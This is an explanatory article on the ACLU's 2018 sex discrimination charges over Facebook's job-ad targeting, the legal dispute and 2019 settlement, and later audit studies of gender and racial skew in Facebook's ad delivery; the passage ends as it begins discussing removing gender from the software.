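# The ACLU's challenge to Facebook ad targeting and discrimination in housing and jobs

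## How Facebook job ads found their audience, and the charges filed in 2018

On September 18, 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Communications Workers of America (CWA, a labor union) and three women looking for work filed sex discrimination charges against Facebook and ten employers. They alleged that the employers had used Facebook's advertising tools to show job ads only to men. They filed the charges with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the laws against discrimination at work. Facebook settled this case and four related ones in March 2019, and agreed to limit what advertisers of housing, jobs and credit could do with those tools. Researchers then found that Facebook's own software could send a job ad mostly to one sex even when the advertiser had excluded nobody.

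### The two stages of an ad

A Facebook ad goes through two stages, which Ali, Korolova and colleagues call ad creation and ad delivery in *Discrimination through optimization* (2019). During creation, the advertiser writes the ad, sets a budget or bid, and chooses which users may see it (ad targeting). During delivery, Facebook decides which of those users actually see it.

According to the ACLU's *Charge of Discrimination* against Facebook, every advertiser in 2018 had to go through three targeting filters: location, age and gender. The defaults were the whole United States, 18 to 65+, and "All." The other gender settings were "Male" and "Female," and both left out users who had chosen neutral pronouns. Advertisers could then include or exclude thousands of optional categories, such as "Soccer Mom" and "Single Dads." They could also upload a list of customers or workers and have Facebook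 find similar users, based on traits that included age and gender. Facebook called the result a Lookalike Audience and used this method to recruit its own staff.

Each time a user scrolls to a place where an ad could go, Facebook runs an auction among the ads whose target audience includes that user. According to Facebook's description, quoted by Ali and colleagues, the slot goes to the ad with the highest "total value," which combines the bid, how well the ad does with users in general, and how interesting this user is likely to find it. An ad with a low bid can therefore beat one with a higher bid if Facebook expects the user to click the first and ignore the second.

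In a hypothetical example, a warehouse near Columbus, Ohio, needs forklift drivers. The manager writes an ad, selects Columbus, ages 18 to 65+ and "All" genders, and bids $1 per click. Two neighbors, a man and a woman, would both like the job, and both open Facebook. Based on what similar users have clicked, Facebook predicts a 2 percent chance that he will click the ad and a 1 percent chance that she will. If total value were simply the bid times that chance, the ad would be worth 2 cents when shown to him and 1 cent when shown to her. (The real calculation includes more, and Facebook has never fully explained it.) A shoe store's ad would be worth 1.5 cents for either of them, so Facebook would show him the forklift ad and her the shoe ad.

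Now suppose the manager had picked "Male." The woman still sees the shoe ad, but this time the forklift ad never entered her auction. A $2 bid would have made the forklift ad worth 2 cents in her slot and won it under the "All" setting, but no bid could have won it under "Male." The 2018 charges were mainly about that setting. The auction's own effect on who saw an ad was still mostly conjecture at the time.

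### The law on discriminatory ads

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main federal law against discrimination at work. It bars employers and employment agencies from refusing to hire people because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin, and from sorting applicants by those traits in ways that deprive them of opportunities. A separate clause bars them from publishing a job ad, or causing anyone to publish one, that indicates a preference based on any of those traits. The clause has an exception for jobs that truly require a person of a given sex, religion or national origin, but there is no exception for race. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967, which protects people aged 40 and over, has a similar clause on ads.

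The Fair Housing Act of 1968 also bans discriminatory ads to sell or rent a home, and the traits it covers include disability and having children. Dwoskin (2018) noted in the Washington Post article *Employers are using Facebook to target job ads for police officers* that lenders are under a similar ban.

Lawyers distinguish two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait, as the warehouse manager does by picking "Male." Disparate impact means that a neutral practice falls more heavily on a protected group without sufficient justification. If the manager leaves the gender setting on "All" but limits the ad to people who like truck racing, and nine in ten of them are men, few women will see the ad even though he hasn't chosen anyone by sex. He would then have to explain how an interest in truck racing is relevant to working with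 forklifts. The ACLU alleged both forms against Facebook.

Advertisers write the ads on Facebook, which complicated the company's legal position. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, shields online services from liability as the publisher of content that others supply. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told the news organization ProPublica in 2017 that Facebook would not be liable if an employer wrote "no one over 55 need apply" in an ad. A federal appeals court had ruled in a fair-housing case that a service can lose this protection if it helps develop the unlawful content. In 2018, it was unclear whether a menu offering "Male" and "Female" counted as such help.

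The ACLU and its partners had to begin with EEOC charges, which are formal complaints that the agency must review before the people complaining can go to court, as Vanian (2018) explained in *ACLU, Labor Union, Allege Facebook's Ad Targeting Discriminates By Gender*. The review can take months. Afterward the EEOC can sue or clear the way for a private suit, according to TLNT (2018), a site for personnel managers. It can also announce that it has "reasonable cause" to believe an employer broke the law. The ACLU later reported such findings against seven of the 66 employers that the CWA and several workers had filed charges against over Facebook job ads.

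### From newspaper columns to the first lawsuits

American newspapers used to print job listings in two columns, "Help wanted: Male" and "Help wanted: Female." In 1967 the newly formed National Organization for Women staged a weeklong protest against the New York Times and other papers. The EEOC then made clear, over the newspapers' objections, that limiting a job posting to one sex was unlawful. Galen Sherwin, an ACLU attorney, tells this history in *How Facebook Is Giving Sex Discrimination in Employment Ads a New Life* (2018). Unlike Facebook's targeted ads, she points out, newspapers went to the general public, so a woman in 1966 could still read the men's column.

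The controversy over Facebook's ad tools began with race. In October 2016, reporters bought an ad in Facebook's housing categories, aimed it at house hunters, and excluded anyone with an "affinity" for African-American, Asian-American or Hispanic people. Facebook approved it within 15 minutes, according to ProPublica's *Facebook lets advertisers exclude users by race*. A later clarification noted that the ad was not for an actual home. Facebook replied that it never asked users their race but assigned an "ethnic affinity" based on the pages and posts they liked. It also said a company might reasonably exclude Hispanic users from an English-language campaign to compare it with one in Spanish.

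On November 3, 2016, six days after the article, three Facebook users filed a class action in federal court in California. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Facebook (Onuoha v. Facebook)* lists it as a challenge to race and national origin discrimination in housing, job and credit ads. A second California case, *Riddick v. Facebook*, seems to have started in state court in 2016, judging by its case number, and moved to federal court on July 26, 2018. Its plaintiffs relied on California civil rights law and alleged discrimination based on sex and age as well as race.

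Facebook promised in February 2017 to have advertisers certify that their housing, job and credit ads were lawful. That November, ProPublica again bought discriminatory housing ads that passed Facebook's review. Facebook then switched off the option to exclude people by "multicultural affinity," its later name for the ethnic categories, as Fortune's *Facebook suspends ad targeting that allows for discrimination* (2017) reported.

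On December 20, 2017, ProPublica and the New York Times published a list of employers that had limited Facebook job ads to certain ages. Verizon had sought financial analysts aged 25 to 36, UPS had sought package handlers aged 18 to 24, and Facebook had aimed many of its own recruiting ads at people aged 25 to 60. Facebook defended age targeting as "an accepted industry practice" that helped people of all ages find work. Some of the employers said their age-limited ads were one part of a campaign that reached everybody, and compared them to ads in Teen Vogue or the AARP magazine. The comparison is weak because a 60-year-old can buy Teen Vogue but can't look up Facebook ads that were limited to younger people.

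The CWA sued T-Mobile, Amazon, Cox and other employers over age limits the same day. In January 2018 it filed an age discrimination charge against Facebook with the EEOC, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Communications Workers of America v. Facebook*.

On March 27, 2018, the National Fair Housing Alliance and three local housing groups sued Facebook in New York. The Alliance had placed ads for a fictional real estate company and asked Facebook to hide them from "parents with toddlers," "moms of high school kids" and several groups in between. Facebook allowed this, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *National Fair Housing Alliance v. Facebook*. This suit, *Mobley*, *Riddick* and the CWA's age charge were the four earlier actions that Facebook settled in 2019.

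In a July 2018 settlement with Washington State, Facebook promised to stop letting advertisers exclude people from seeing housing, job, credit and insurance ads because of race, religion, national origin, disability or military status, Dwoskin reported. In August, shortly after the federal housing department filed its own complaint, Facebook said it would remove more than 5,000 targeting options. The Washington list did not include sex or age, and advertisers could still use the gender menu. Sherwin told Vanian, "You would think it would be low hanging fruit."

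### The September 2018 charges

The complainants filed eleven charges, one against Facebook and one against each employer. The lead complainant, Bobbi Spees, was 36, lived in McKean County, Pennsylvania, and had been looking for full-time work for about three and a half years. Linda Bradley, 45, of Franklin County, Ohio, had recently lost a longstanding job at a call center. Renia Hudson, 58, lived in Chicago and had been unemployed or job hunting for two years. The CWA joined on behalf of its members, more than 700,000 people, about half of them women. The ACLU and Outten & Golden, an employment law firm already handling the union's age cases, represented them all. They also sought to represent every woman and other non-male user whom Facebook had kept from seeing a job ad because of sex.

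Most of the ads were for work that men dominate. The City of Greensboro, North Carolina, advertised for police officers. Renewal by Andersen, which replaces windows, advertised for construction workers, and Xenith, which makes athletic equipment, advertised for sales staff. The other employers were Rice Tire, which sells tires and repairs cars; Defenders, which installs home security systems; JK Moving Services, a moving company; Nebraska Furniture Mart, a furniture store; Need Work Today, which finds workers for farms, builders, truckers and aviation firms; Abas USA, which develops business software; and a roofing company.

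The lawyers found the ads with the help of ordinary Facebook users, who searched for work on job sites and on Facebook so that the system would register their interest. The ACLU told Dwoskin that job ads from the ten employers then appeared in the men's feeds but not in the women's. When the men clicked the link next to each ad, "Why am I seeing this ad?", they saw a notice describing whom the advertiser wanted to reach.

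Because the notice came from Facebook, it is good evidence of how an employer had targeted a particular ad, but it doesn't show how common such ads were. Ali and colleagues also cite earlier research that found the notices incomplete and at times misleading.

The notice on one roofing ad said that Enhanced Roofing & Remodeling "wants to reach men ages 23 to 50" who lived or had recently been near Silver Spring, Maryland, as Roofing Contractor's *Virginia contractor named in ACLU complaint* reported. The company had narrowed all three mandatory filters, changing location from the whole country to one suburb of Washington, age from 18 to 65+ to 23 to 50, and gender from "All" to "Male." A 35-year-old man in Silver Spring was eligible to see the ad, but he would see it only if it won an auction for one of his ad slots. A 35-year-old woman there was not eligible, regardless of her roofing experience,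 and neither was a 51-year-old man.

None of the three complainants lived near Silver Spring, so the roofing ad's location filter would probably have excluded them even with gender set to "All." Spees and Bradley were within the ad's age range, but Hudson was too old. The ACLU wrote in the charge that each of them was willing to work outside her area. The union had members across the country, so it was more likely to include someone excluded only by the gender setting.

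Greensboro targeted its police ad at men aged 25 to 35, according to the ACLU's *Charge of Discrimination* against the city. Spees was a woman and a year outside that age range. She was too young to bring an age claim under federal law, so only Bradley, Hudson and the union did. The charges against the employers covered both sex and age, while the new charge against Facebook covered only sex. The Greensboro ad also linked to a list of the city's other openings, so people who never saw the ad missed that route to those jobs too.

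Facebook replied that discrimination had no place on its service and that it looked forward to defending its practices. Renewal by Andersen described itself as an equal opportunity employer. The roofing company did not respond to Roofing Contractor. Abas USA called the charges "irresponsible and false" and told Vanian that it had used a targeted ad to include women. It could have done so even if the ACLU was right about the ad it found, because a company can run separate ads for men and women, and a man who clicks on his notice learns only about the ad he was shown.

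## Who answers for a discriminatory ad: the legal dispute and the 2019 settlement

When an employer set the audience for a job ad to "Male" in 2018, Facebook showed the ad only to men. The ACLU and the CWA held both the employer and Facebook responsible. Facebook argued that only the advertiser could be held responsible.

### The case against Facebook

Title VII forbids job ads that indicate a preference for one sex, as newspaper columns headed "Help wanted: Male" did. A separate clause forbids sorting people by sex, which Facebook's "Male" setting did. The ACLU argued that the setting also indicated a preference, because Facebook and the employer both published a discriminatory statement in the "Why am I seeing this ad?" notice.

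Privacy SOS, a website of the ACLU of Massachusetts, also compared the ads to "Help Wanted – Men Only" and cited the Supreme Court's 1973 ruling in *Pittsburgh Press*. The Court upheld an order, issued under a city ordinance, that barred a newspaper from sorting job ads into columns by sex. The newspaper was responsible for the columns even though it had put the ads where advertisers wanted them. The ruling helps the ACLU's argument a good deal, although it came 23 years before Section 230.

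The ACLU said Facebook was liable as an employer because it used Lookalike Audience to recruit its own staff. It said Facebook was also liable as an employment agency, which under Title VII includes anyone who regularly undertakes to find workers for employers. The ACLU argued that Facebook fit that definition because it helped build job ads, supplied user data, sent the ads to the people selected, collected payment and reported how the ads did with each sex. The ACLU also said Facebook was liable as the advertisers' agent when it published their ads.

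The agency theory is the boldest of these. A headhunter who agreed to contact only men would clearly be liable, but a headhunter knows what job is being filled, while Facebook offered the same targeting options to employers and shoe stores. The ACLU accepted that targeting clothing ads by gender might be lawful, but argued that Facebook knew employers were misusing the options. In December 2017, the CWA's lawsuit against T-Mobile and others had disclosed an ad in which the security company Defenders sought "men ages 20 to 40." Facebook continued to offer employers three gender settings, two of which were unlawful for nearly any job.

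The ACLU called Lookalike Audience "legally indistinguishable from word-of-mouth hiring." If a company with a mostly male staff fills its openings through employees' friends, the news mostly reaches other men. An employer can get the same result without selecting a gender by uploading a list of its staff and asking Facebook for similar people. The comparison may understate the problem, because word of mouth is a neutral practice with a lopsided result, while Lookalike Audience used gender as an input. The ACLU therefore also alleged disparate treatment.

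### The defense

Facebook made its fullest arguments in the housing groups' lawsuit, because the ACLU's charge never reached a court. MediaPost's *Facebook Seeks Dismissal Of Suit Over Discriminatory Housing Ads* quotes the company's 2018 motion. Facebook wrote that whatever made the ads unlawful "is controlled by third-party advertisers," and that the plaintiffs "do not and cannot allege that Facebook makes these decisions." Facebook argued that Section 230 therefore protected it as the host of other people's content. In a later filing, quoted in MediaPost's *Facebook Strikes Back Against DOJ Over Illegal Housing Ads*, the company added that most ads on Facebook had nothing to do with housing, so the tools had "overwhelmingly lawful uses."

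On August 17, 2018, the Justice Department filed a statement contending that Section 230 did not bar the suit, according to the department's *National Fair Housing Alliance v. Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*. Facebook had mined its users' data and sorted them into the categories it offered advertisers, and the government said the argument that advertisers alone decide was "specious," as MediaPost reported.

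Employers could separately argue that a targeted ad might be one part of a wider search. Rob Goldman, then Facebook's vice president of ads, wrote in *This Time, ProPublica, We Disagree* that what matters is whether the marketing is "broadly based and inclusive." He was defending age targeting, but the same reasoning applies to gender. He explained that Facebook's own recruiters might show pictures of women or older people to different audiences within one campaign.

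Amazon and T-Mobile went further in the CWA's age case, where their lawyers wrote that courts "focus on what an ad says, not who receives it" (quoted in Claims Journal, 2019). That is a good argument against claims under the clause on publishing a preference, since a roofing ad need not mention sex, but it is less effective against claims under the clause on sorting applicants.

Abas USA's reply that it had used a targeted ad to include women amounts to the wider-search defense. That defense depends on Abas having also run an ad offering women the same job. Facebook kept copies of ads and their settings, so Abas could presumably have proved that such an ad ran. If it did, the ACLU would have had trouble showing that anyone lost an opportunity. The publishing clause might still apply, because each version would have come with a notice naming one sex.

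### The EEOC's findings against employers

In July 2019, the acting director of the EEOC's Washington field office sent reasonable-cause findings to seven companies, Claims Journal reported. Three were among the ten employers charged in September 2018: Nebraska Furniture Mart, Renewal by Andersen, and Sandhills Publishing, which runs Need Work Today. According to the ACLU's *In Historic Decision on Digital Bias, EEOC Finds Employers Violated Federal Law*, the agency found that those three had excluded both women and older workers, and that Capital One, Edward Jones, Enterprise Holdings and DriveTime had excluded older workers.

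In the brief reasoning quoted, the EEOC treated it as enough that the employers had advertised on social media while "limiting the audience for their advertisement" to men or to younger people. It also wrote that Capital One and Enterprise had "used language" to limit the age of people who could view their ads. That is an odd way to describe a menu setting, and perhaps the agency wanted to fit the setting into a law about what ads indicate.

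All seven employers denied wrongdoing, according to Banking Dive. Edward Jones told CNN (2019) that it "strongly" disagreed and was trying to hire "across all demographics." In Bloomberg Law's *Facebook Job Ad Bias Claims Would Be Tough to Prove, Lawyers Say* (2019), lawyers and professors predicted that employers would have the advantage in court. Someone suing over age has to prove that age was the deciding factor, and two federal appeals courts had ruled that job applicants couldn't bring disparate impact claims under the age law. An employer could also point to the rest of its recruiting. Much of this applies only to age claims, so the three employers accused of excluding women were in a weaker position.

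A reasonable-cause finding opens settlement talks and is not a verdict. The ACLU's *Facebook EEOC Complaints*, a case page last updated in September 2019, lists no outcome for any of the ten employers. ProPublica reported that month that most of the other complaints were still pending. These talks are confidential by law, so some employers may have settled quietly. The agency made no finding about Facebook, because the CWA and the workers had agreed in March to withdraw their charges against the company.

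### Whether offering the filter is enough

The main precedent on Facebook's own liability is a 2008 ruling on Roommates.com, a site that matched people who had a spare room with people who needed one. Users had to use menus to state the sex, sexual orientation and family status of the people they wanted to live with, and the site used the answers to decide which listings others could see. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that Section 230 did not protect this, because the company had helped develop the allegedly unlawful content by requiring the answers and acting on them. The company kept its immunity for an open comments box, where users could write what they liked. The judges added that a site with general-purpose filters would be protected "so long as it does not require the use of discriminatory criteria."

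Roommates.com won the case in 2012, when the same court held that the Fair Housing Act doesn't cover the choice of a roommate. That decision left the court's earlier reading of Section 230 in place.

Facebook stressed that no advertiser had to discriminate. That alone doesn't distinguish the two cases, since Roommates.com users could also give harmless answers. A better distinction is that Roommates.com asked its questions only about housing, while Facebook offered the same targeting menu to advertisers of all kinds. But by December 2017, according to Rob Goldman, Facebook had begun asking employers to certify that their job ads were lawful. Once it could recognize a job ad, it could have removed the "Male" and "Female" settings from that ad, so the general-purpose defense looks weak for those ads, at least.

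Judges have split on who answers for a discriminatory ad. In 2021 a federal judge in California dismissed *Vargas v. Facebook*, a suit over housing ads, because use of the targeting tools was "neither mandated nor inherently discriminatory," as Santa Clara law professor Eric Goldman reported in *Facebook Defeats Lawsuit Over Discriminatory Housing Ads* (2021). The Ninth Circuit ruled the other way in June 2023, in a decision that does not bind later courts. The law firm Pillsbury complained that the ruling had introduced "meaningful ambiguity" about platforms' responsibility.

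A California state court then went further in the case of Samantha Liapes, 48, who had no life insurance and wanted to see ads for it. According to her complaint, one insurance advertiser had limited its ad to people aged 25 to 45 and another to men aged 30 to 49. She sued under the state's Unruh Civil Rights Act, which covers only intentional discrimination unless the claim involves disability. The ACLU (2023) pointed out in a brief supporting her that Facebook's 2019 reforms had left age and gender targeting of insurance ads in place.

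A trial judge dismissed her case, calling the tools neutral. The California Court of Appeal reversed that decision in September 2023, in *Liapes v. Facebook*. Facebook argued that it had merely followed advertisers' selections, but the judges replied that it had sorted the users, given advertisers the targeting options and sent the ads, and could have rejected them. Its training material had suggested that a company with mostly female customers might "set your audience to reach women and exclude men." On Section 230, the judges saw "little difference" between Facebook's tools and those of Roommates.com. Facebook also raised a defense like Abas's, that insurers might have run parallel ads for women. The judges left that question for later, because at this stage they had to assume Liapes's allegations were true.

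Eric Goldman (2023), in *Does California's Anti-Discrimination Law Ban Ad Targeting?*, thought the judges were credulous about how far Facebook "approved" each ad. He also faulted them for ignoring *Taamneh*, a May 2023 U.S. Supreme Court decision on when a company aids someone else's wrongdoing. Meta asked the California Supreme Court to step in, arguing that ad targeting had "never been held to violate general anti-discrimination laws." NetChoice, a tech industry group, warned that the ruling would "effectively ban" targeted advertising, according to MediaPost's *Recent Ruling Against Meta Threatens Ad Targeting, Tech Industry Warns*.

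On January 10, 2024, the Supreme Court of California declined to review the ruling or remove its force as precedent, according to the court's *Results from the petition conference 1/10/24* (2024). The case page of Outten & Golden, which represents Liapes, lists no later event. The ruling favors the ACLU's view of Section 230, but it does not establish that Facebook discriminated or settle whether Facebook is an employment agency under Title VII.

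### The March 2019 settlement

The settlement of March 19, 2019, left these questions undecided in the ACLU's case. The ACLU's charge ended in a private agreement, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Spees v. Facebook*. In the *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2019) between the National Fair Housing Alliance and Facebook, Facebook denied all wrongdoing, and the housing groups promised never to describe the deal as an admission. Negotiations had taken more than 18 months, according to the ACLU's *Facebook Agrees to Sweeping Reforms to Curb Discriminatory Ad Targeting Practices* (2019), so they began about a year before the ACLU filed its charge.

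The ACLU's *Programmatic Relief* sets out the changes. By September 30, 2019, Facebook had to open a separate portal for housing, employment and credit ads. By the end of the year, it had to apply limits at least as strict as the portal's wherever else advertisers could create these ads. Advertisers had to declare such ads, and Facebook had to use software and human reviewers to look for undeclared ones.

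Meta still applies most of the targeting limits in 2026. In July, ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks companies' terms, recorded the requirement that advertisers declare these ads. Meta's guide for developers, *Ads and Commerce*, describes the fixed age and gender settings. *Special Ad Categories*, by the marketing consultant Loomer, gives the minimum targeting radius as 15 miles.

| Targeting by | 2019 settlement | Meta's rules in 2026 |
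|---|---|---|
| Age | Not allowed | Generally fixed at 18 to 65+ |
| Gender | Not allowed | Fixed at all genders |
| Location | No zip codes; at least 15 miles around an address or city center | No zip codes; 15-mile minimum |
| Interests and other categories | None related to protected traits; no exclusions | Some unavailable; no exclusions |
| Similarity to an uploaded list | Lookalike Audience without age, gender, zip code and certain other inputs | Not available |

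The location rules were aimed at race, because advertisers who choose zip codes in segregated areas can also choose the racial mix of their audience. A 15-mile circle makes that harder. Facebook renamed its revised Lookalike Audience tool "Special Ad Audience." It could still use country, region, profession, field of study and most online behavior, and researchers soon tested whether removing the other inputs had made a difference. Meta has since stopped advertisers from creating these audiences, according to its developer pages. In early 2025, it widened the credit category to cover financial products and services.

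Facebook also agreed to build a page where anyone could search current housing ads, including ads aimed at other people. This restored some of the openness of newspaper ads, but the settlement did not require a similar page for job ads.

The housing groups could place test ads if they made sure no users saw them, for instance by scheduling each ad two weeks ahead and then canceling it. These tests could show whether the portal offered a forbidden option, but not who would have seen a real ad. Facebook also had to meet the plaintiffs every six months. In its meetings with the National Fair Housing Alliance, it had to confirm which tools were available, "not how those audience selection tools are used."

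Facebook promised to study algorithmic bias with outside experts, share its progress and consider "any feasible reforms," but it did not promise to fix whatever problems the studies found.

Facebook paid the housing groups $1.95 million and gave them $500,000 in ad credit. It paid nearly $3 million across the ACLU's case, the CWA's age case and *Mobley*, partly to cover legal fees. Together the cash payments roughly match the $5 million reported in Axios' *ACLU reaches settlement with Facebook over discriminatory ads* (2019).

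The settlement lasted three years from the portal's launch, so the plaintiffs' rights to test and to hold meetings expired around the fall of 2022. Meta kept its targeting limits after that, and a separate federal housing case imposed further duties on the company.

### Employers who want to reach women

The limits also prevent employers from using the gender menu to recruit more women. Rae Vann of the Center for Workplace Compliance told Bloomberg Law that targeted recruiting sometimes brings in a more diverse pool of applicants. Robin Shea, an employment lawyer, noted that the Labor Department had long encouraged federal contractors to direct recruiting at protected groups, for example through minority newspapers.

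A job ad shown only to women carries its own legal risk, because Title VII protects men too. An extra ad for women, on top of one open to everybody, would be easier to defend, but the portal doesn't let employers target by gender in either case. An employer can still choose pictures and wording that appeal to women, or recruit through women's organizations outside Facebook.

The ads behind the 2018 charges excluded women, but the lawyers had been looking for such ads, so the charges don't show how often employers used the gender menu to seek women out. Removing the menu was probably still right, because a men-only ad shuts women out completely and an employer has other ways to invite them. Losing the menu matters most when an ad open to everyone mostly reaches men anyway. This happened to the warehouse manager near Columbus, whose $1 bid won the man's ad slot but lost the woman's to a shoe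 store. In 2018 he could have added a second ad, set to "Female," with a $2 bid. Under the portal's rules he has to raise his bid for everyone, and may pay more for the men he was already reaching.

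## Who sees a job ad when the advertiser excludes no one

Under the 2019 settlement, the warehouse manager near Columbus has to offer his forklift ad to both men and women, but Facebook's auction can still show it mostly to men. Critics argue that the delivery algorithm reproduces the exclusion that the settlement banned, but less visibly. The men-only ads of 2018 came with a notice disclosing that the employer had chosen to target men, but when the auction produces the skew, the employer has made no such choice to disclose.

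The other view is that a lopsided audience can have innocent causes. Women may cost more to reach, men may be more interested in the job, or more men may be qualified for it. In March 2019 the federal housing department sued Facebook, blaming ad delivery as well as targeting. Facebook replied that the department had "no evidence," according to Ali and colleagues, who published their own experiments within days.

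The main experiments ran between about 2016 and 2021, so they tested older versions of Facebook's software. All of them predate Meta's Variance Reduction System, which is supposed to make the audience that sees an ad more like the audience eligible to see it.

### The price of reaching women

In 2016, a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and math (STEM) ran the same Facebook ad in 191 countries, open to everyone over 18. Lambrecht and Tucker reported in *Algorithmic Bias?* (2019) that Facebook showed it to over 20 percent more men than women. The gap was wide in mid-career, with 412,457 impressions for men aged 35 to 44 and 283,596 for women of that age.

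Women clicked on 0.167 percent of the ad impressions they got, compared with 0.131 percent for men. Women also used Facebook more than men did, and the gap in reach had no clear relation to how many women in a country worked or went to school.

Lambrecht and Tucker's explanation is that companies selling consumer goods bid up the price of showing ads to women. Facebook's suggested bids averaged about 5 cents higher for women, with the largest premiums for women aged 25 to 44. Data from an online retailer may explain why advertisers pay more, as women who clicked on its ads were more likely than men to put something in their shopping carts. "Female eyeballs are more expensive," Tucker said in Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men*, and an algorithm that minimizes costs will avoid showing ads to women.

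The website paid about 12 cents per click for both sexes, which seems to contradict this explanation. But that average covers only the auctions it won, and in most countries it bid no more than 20 cents. If women's slots often sold for more than that, the website lost those auctions and the average leaves them out. The explanation therefore rests on suggested bids and not on the auctions themselves, and Lambrecht and Tucker call it "suggestive rather than conclusive."

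The researchers also tried to even out the audience by running separate ads for men and women. Facebook rejected these because its rules barred job ads aimed at one sex. It is unclear how the men-only ads in the ACLU's charges got past those rules.

Ali and colleagues tested the effect of money more directly. They ran one ad many times to the same eligible audience, changing only the daily budget, from $1 to $50. Men made up more than 55 percent of the people reached at very low budgets and less than 45 percent at high budgets. An employer with little to spend will therefore reach proportionally fewer women without knowing it. But a shift of about ten points is far too small to produce an audience that is 90 percent male.

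### The content of the ad

To hold the price effect constant, Ali and colleagues advertised eleven kinds of work at the same time, with the same budget and eligible audience. Other advertisers' bids for women should therefore have affected the lumberjack and supermarket ads equally. Only the text, picture and link differed. Each job's ad had five versions, four showing a person (a white man, a white woman, a Black man or a Black woman) and one showing nobody.

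Facebook tells advertisers the sex of the people an ad reached, but not their race, so the researchers inferred race from location. They uploaded a list of North Carolina voters that included only white people from the areas around Raleigh and Wilmington and only Black people from Charlotte, Greensboro and some other areas. If Facebook reported that someone in Raleigh had seen an ad, they counted that person as white. About 10 percent of the ads went to people outside these areas, whose race they couldn't infer.

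The ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90 percent male and 72 percent white. The audience for supermarket cashier jobs was 85 percent female, and the audience for taxi jobs was 75 percent Black. The advertiser used identical targeting for every ad, so targeting can't explain these differences. Competition from other advertisers alone can't explain them either.

The results on sex are firmer than those on race. The white and Black voters lived in different places, so a lumber ad that appealed to people around Raleigh would look like an ad that skewed white. To control for this, the researchers ran each housing ad a second time to a list with the races swapped between the two sets of places, but they did not do this for the job ads. Some of the housing ads still reached an audience that was 72 percent Black, while others reached one that was 51 percent Black.

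Facebook might have arrived at these audiences by showing each ad to a mixed group and adjusting to the early clicks. To test that idea, Ali and colleagues ran ads with five pictures likely to appeal to men and five likely to appeal to women, all made 98 percent transparent. Users saw a white square, but a machine could still read the picture in the file. When all US adults were eligible, the audience was about 60 percent men for the ads with "male" pictures and about 45 percent men for those with "female" pictures. The results were not noticeably different when people could see the pictures.

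These ads all looked like white squares to users, so users' reactions to them didn't cause the skew. Facebook's software had apparently classified the pictures and predicted who would be interested. In another test, the researchers swapped the pictures on a bodybuilding ad and a cosmetics ad after six and a half hours. Within an hour, each ad was reaching the kind of audience the other had reached before, although men and women hadn't changed how often they clicked.

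The predictions most likely came from what users had clicked in the past. If so, the prediction that men like lumber ads may be accurate. Ali and colleagues accept that relevance can work as intended in other fields. Their ad for country albums reached an audience that was 80 percent white, and their ad for hip-hop albums reached one that was 13 percent white, but hardly anyone loses an opportunity that way. With job ads, people do lose opportunities. The woman near Columbus who wants to drive a forklift misses the ad because of what other women clicked.

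### Two jobs with the same requirements

Differences in qualifications could still explain why men and women see different job ads. Employers may lawfully look for people who can do the job, and if more men than women have worked in lumber, an algorithm that selects for experience will select more men. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) designed an experiment to separate the effects of qualifications and sex. They advertised pairs of jobs with similar requirements, where men tended to hold one job and women the other.

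The researchers' first pair of ads was for delivery drivers at Domino's and at Instacart, a grocery delivery service. The two jobs require about the same skills, but 98 percent of Domino's drivers were men, according to a company report from Britain, while more than half of Instacart's were women. The researchers ran both ads at once in February 2021, for the same North Carolina audience of roughly equal numbers of men and women. If Facebook considered only qualifications, women should have made up about the same share of the people who saw each ad.

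Two shares are never exactly equal, so the researchers used a Z-test to check whether the gap was larger than chance would normally produce:

Z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of women in the two audiences, p is the share in both audiences combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the audience sizes. A Z above 1.96 counts as significant because chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5 percent of the time. Suppose each ad has 1,000 viewers. If 55 percent of one audience and 45 percent of the other are women, Z is about 4.5, and the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. With shares of 51 and 49 percent, Z is about 0.9, so chance could easily explain the gap.

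Facebook showed the Domino's ad to a larger share of men in all three trials, each with a different group of voters. Netflix employed a larger share of women in technical jobs than Nvidia did, and its ad for software engineers also reached a larger share of women. The last pair of ads was for sales jobs at Reeds Jewelers and Leith Automotive, a car dealer. Nationally, women held 62 percent of sales jobs in jewelry stores and 17.9 percent in car dealerships, and Facebook showed the Reeds ad to a larger share of women. The skew was significant in all nine Facebook trials.

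The test treats every impression as a separate person, so someone who sees an ad four times counts as four people. This makes the result look more certain than it is. But Z was 11 or more for the sales jobs on Facebook. If every viewer had seen those ads four times, the correct Z would be about half that, still well above 1.96.

On LinkedIn, eight of nine trials of the same job pairs showed no significant skew. The ninth was barely significant, with a Z of 2.15. The paper calls the direction of that skew surprising, but the direction it describes is the one it had predicted. With nine trials, there is more than a one-in-three chance that at least one will be significant by chance alone.

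The contrast suggests that a platform can deliver job ads without Facebook's degree of skew, but LinkedIn's result is less certain than Facebook's. LinkedIn doesn't report viewers' sex, so the researchers inferred it from each viewer's county, which LinkedIn withheld for 31 to 44 percent of the views they checked. Some of the samples were also small. With 400 views per ad, the test detects only gaps of about 7 percentage points or more.

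The advertiser's instructions also affected the skew. In the main trials, the researchers had asked Facebook for "conversions," or people likely to act on the ad, for instance by applying. Facebook could say that it had done what the employer wanted. So Imana and colleagues ran the Facebook ads again and asked only for "reach," or as many people as possible. The gaps shrank, but seven of nine trials still showed a significant skew. An employer can probably reduce the problem by choosing reach, but it would then pay to show the ad to people who won't apply.

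These experiments rule out qualifications, but not interest, as the explanation for the gap within each pair. So many women already drove for Instacart that women may have been more interested in its ad. Korolova conceded to The Intercept (2021) that skew based on users' earlier behavior "is possible," but objected that Facebook may then be "overruling advertiser desires for broad and diverse outreach" to serve its own business. Her objection seems right for the reach ads, because an employer who asks to reach as many people as possible hasn't asked Facebook to guess which sex will be more interested.

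### Taking gender out of the software

One remedy is to keep users' gender out of the software. Facebook tried this under the settlement by replacing Lookalike Audience with Special Ad Audience for housing, employment and credit ads.

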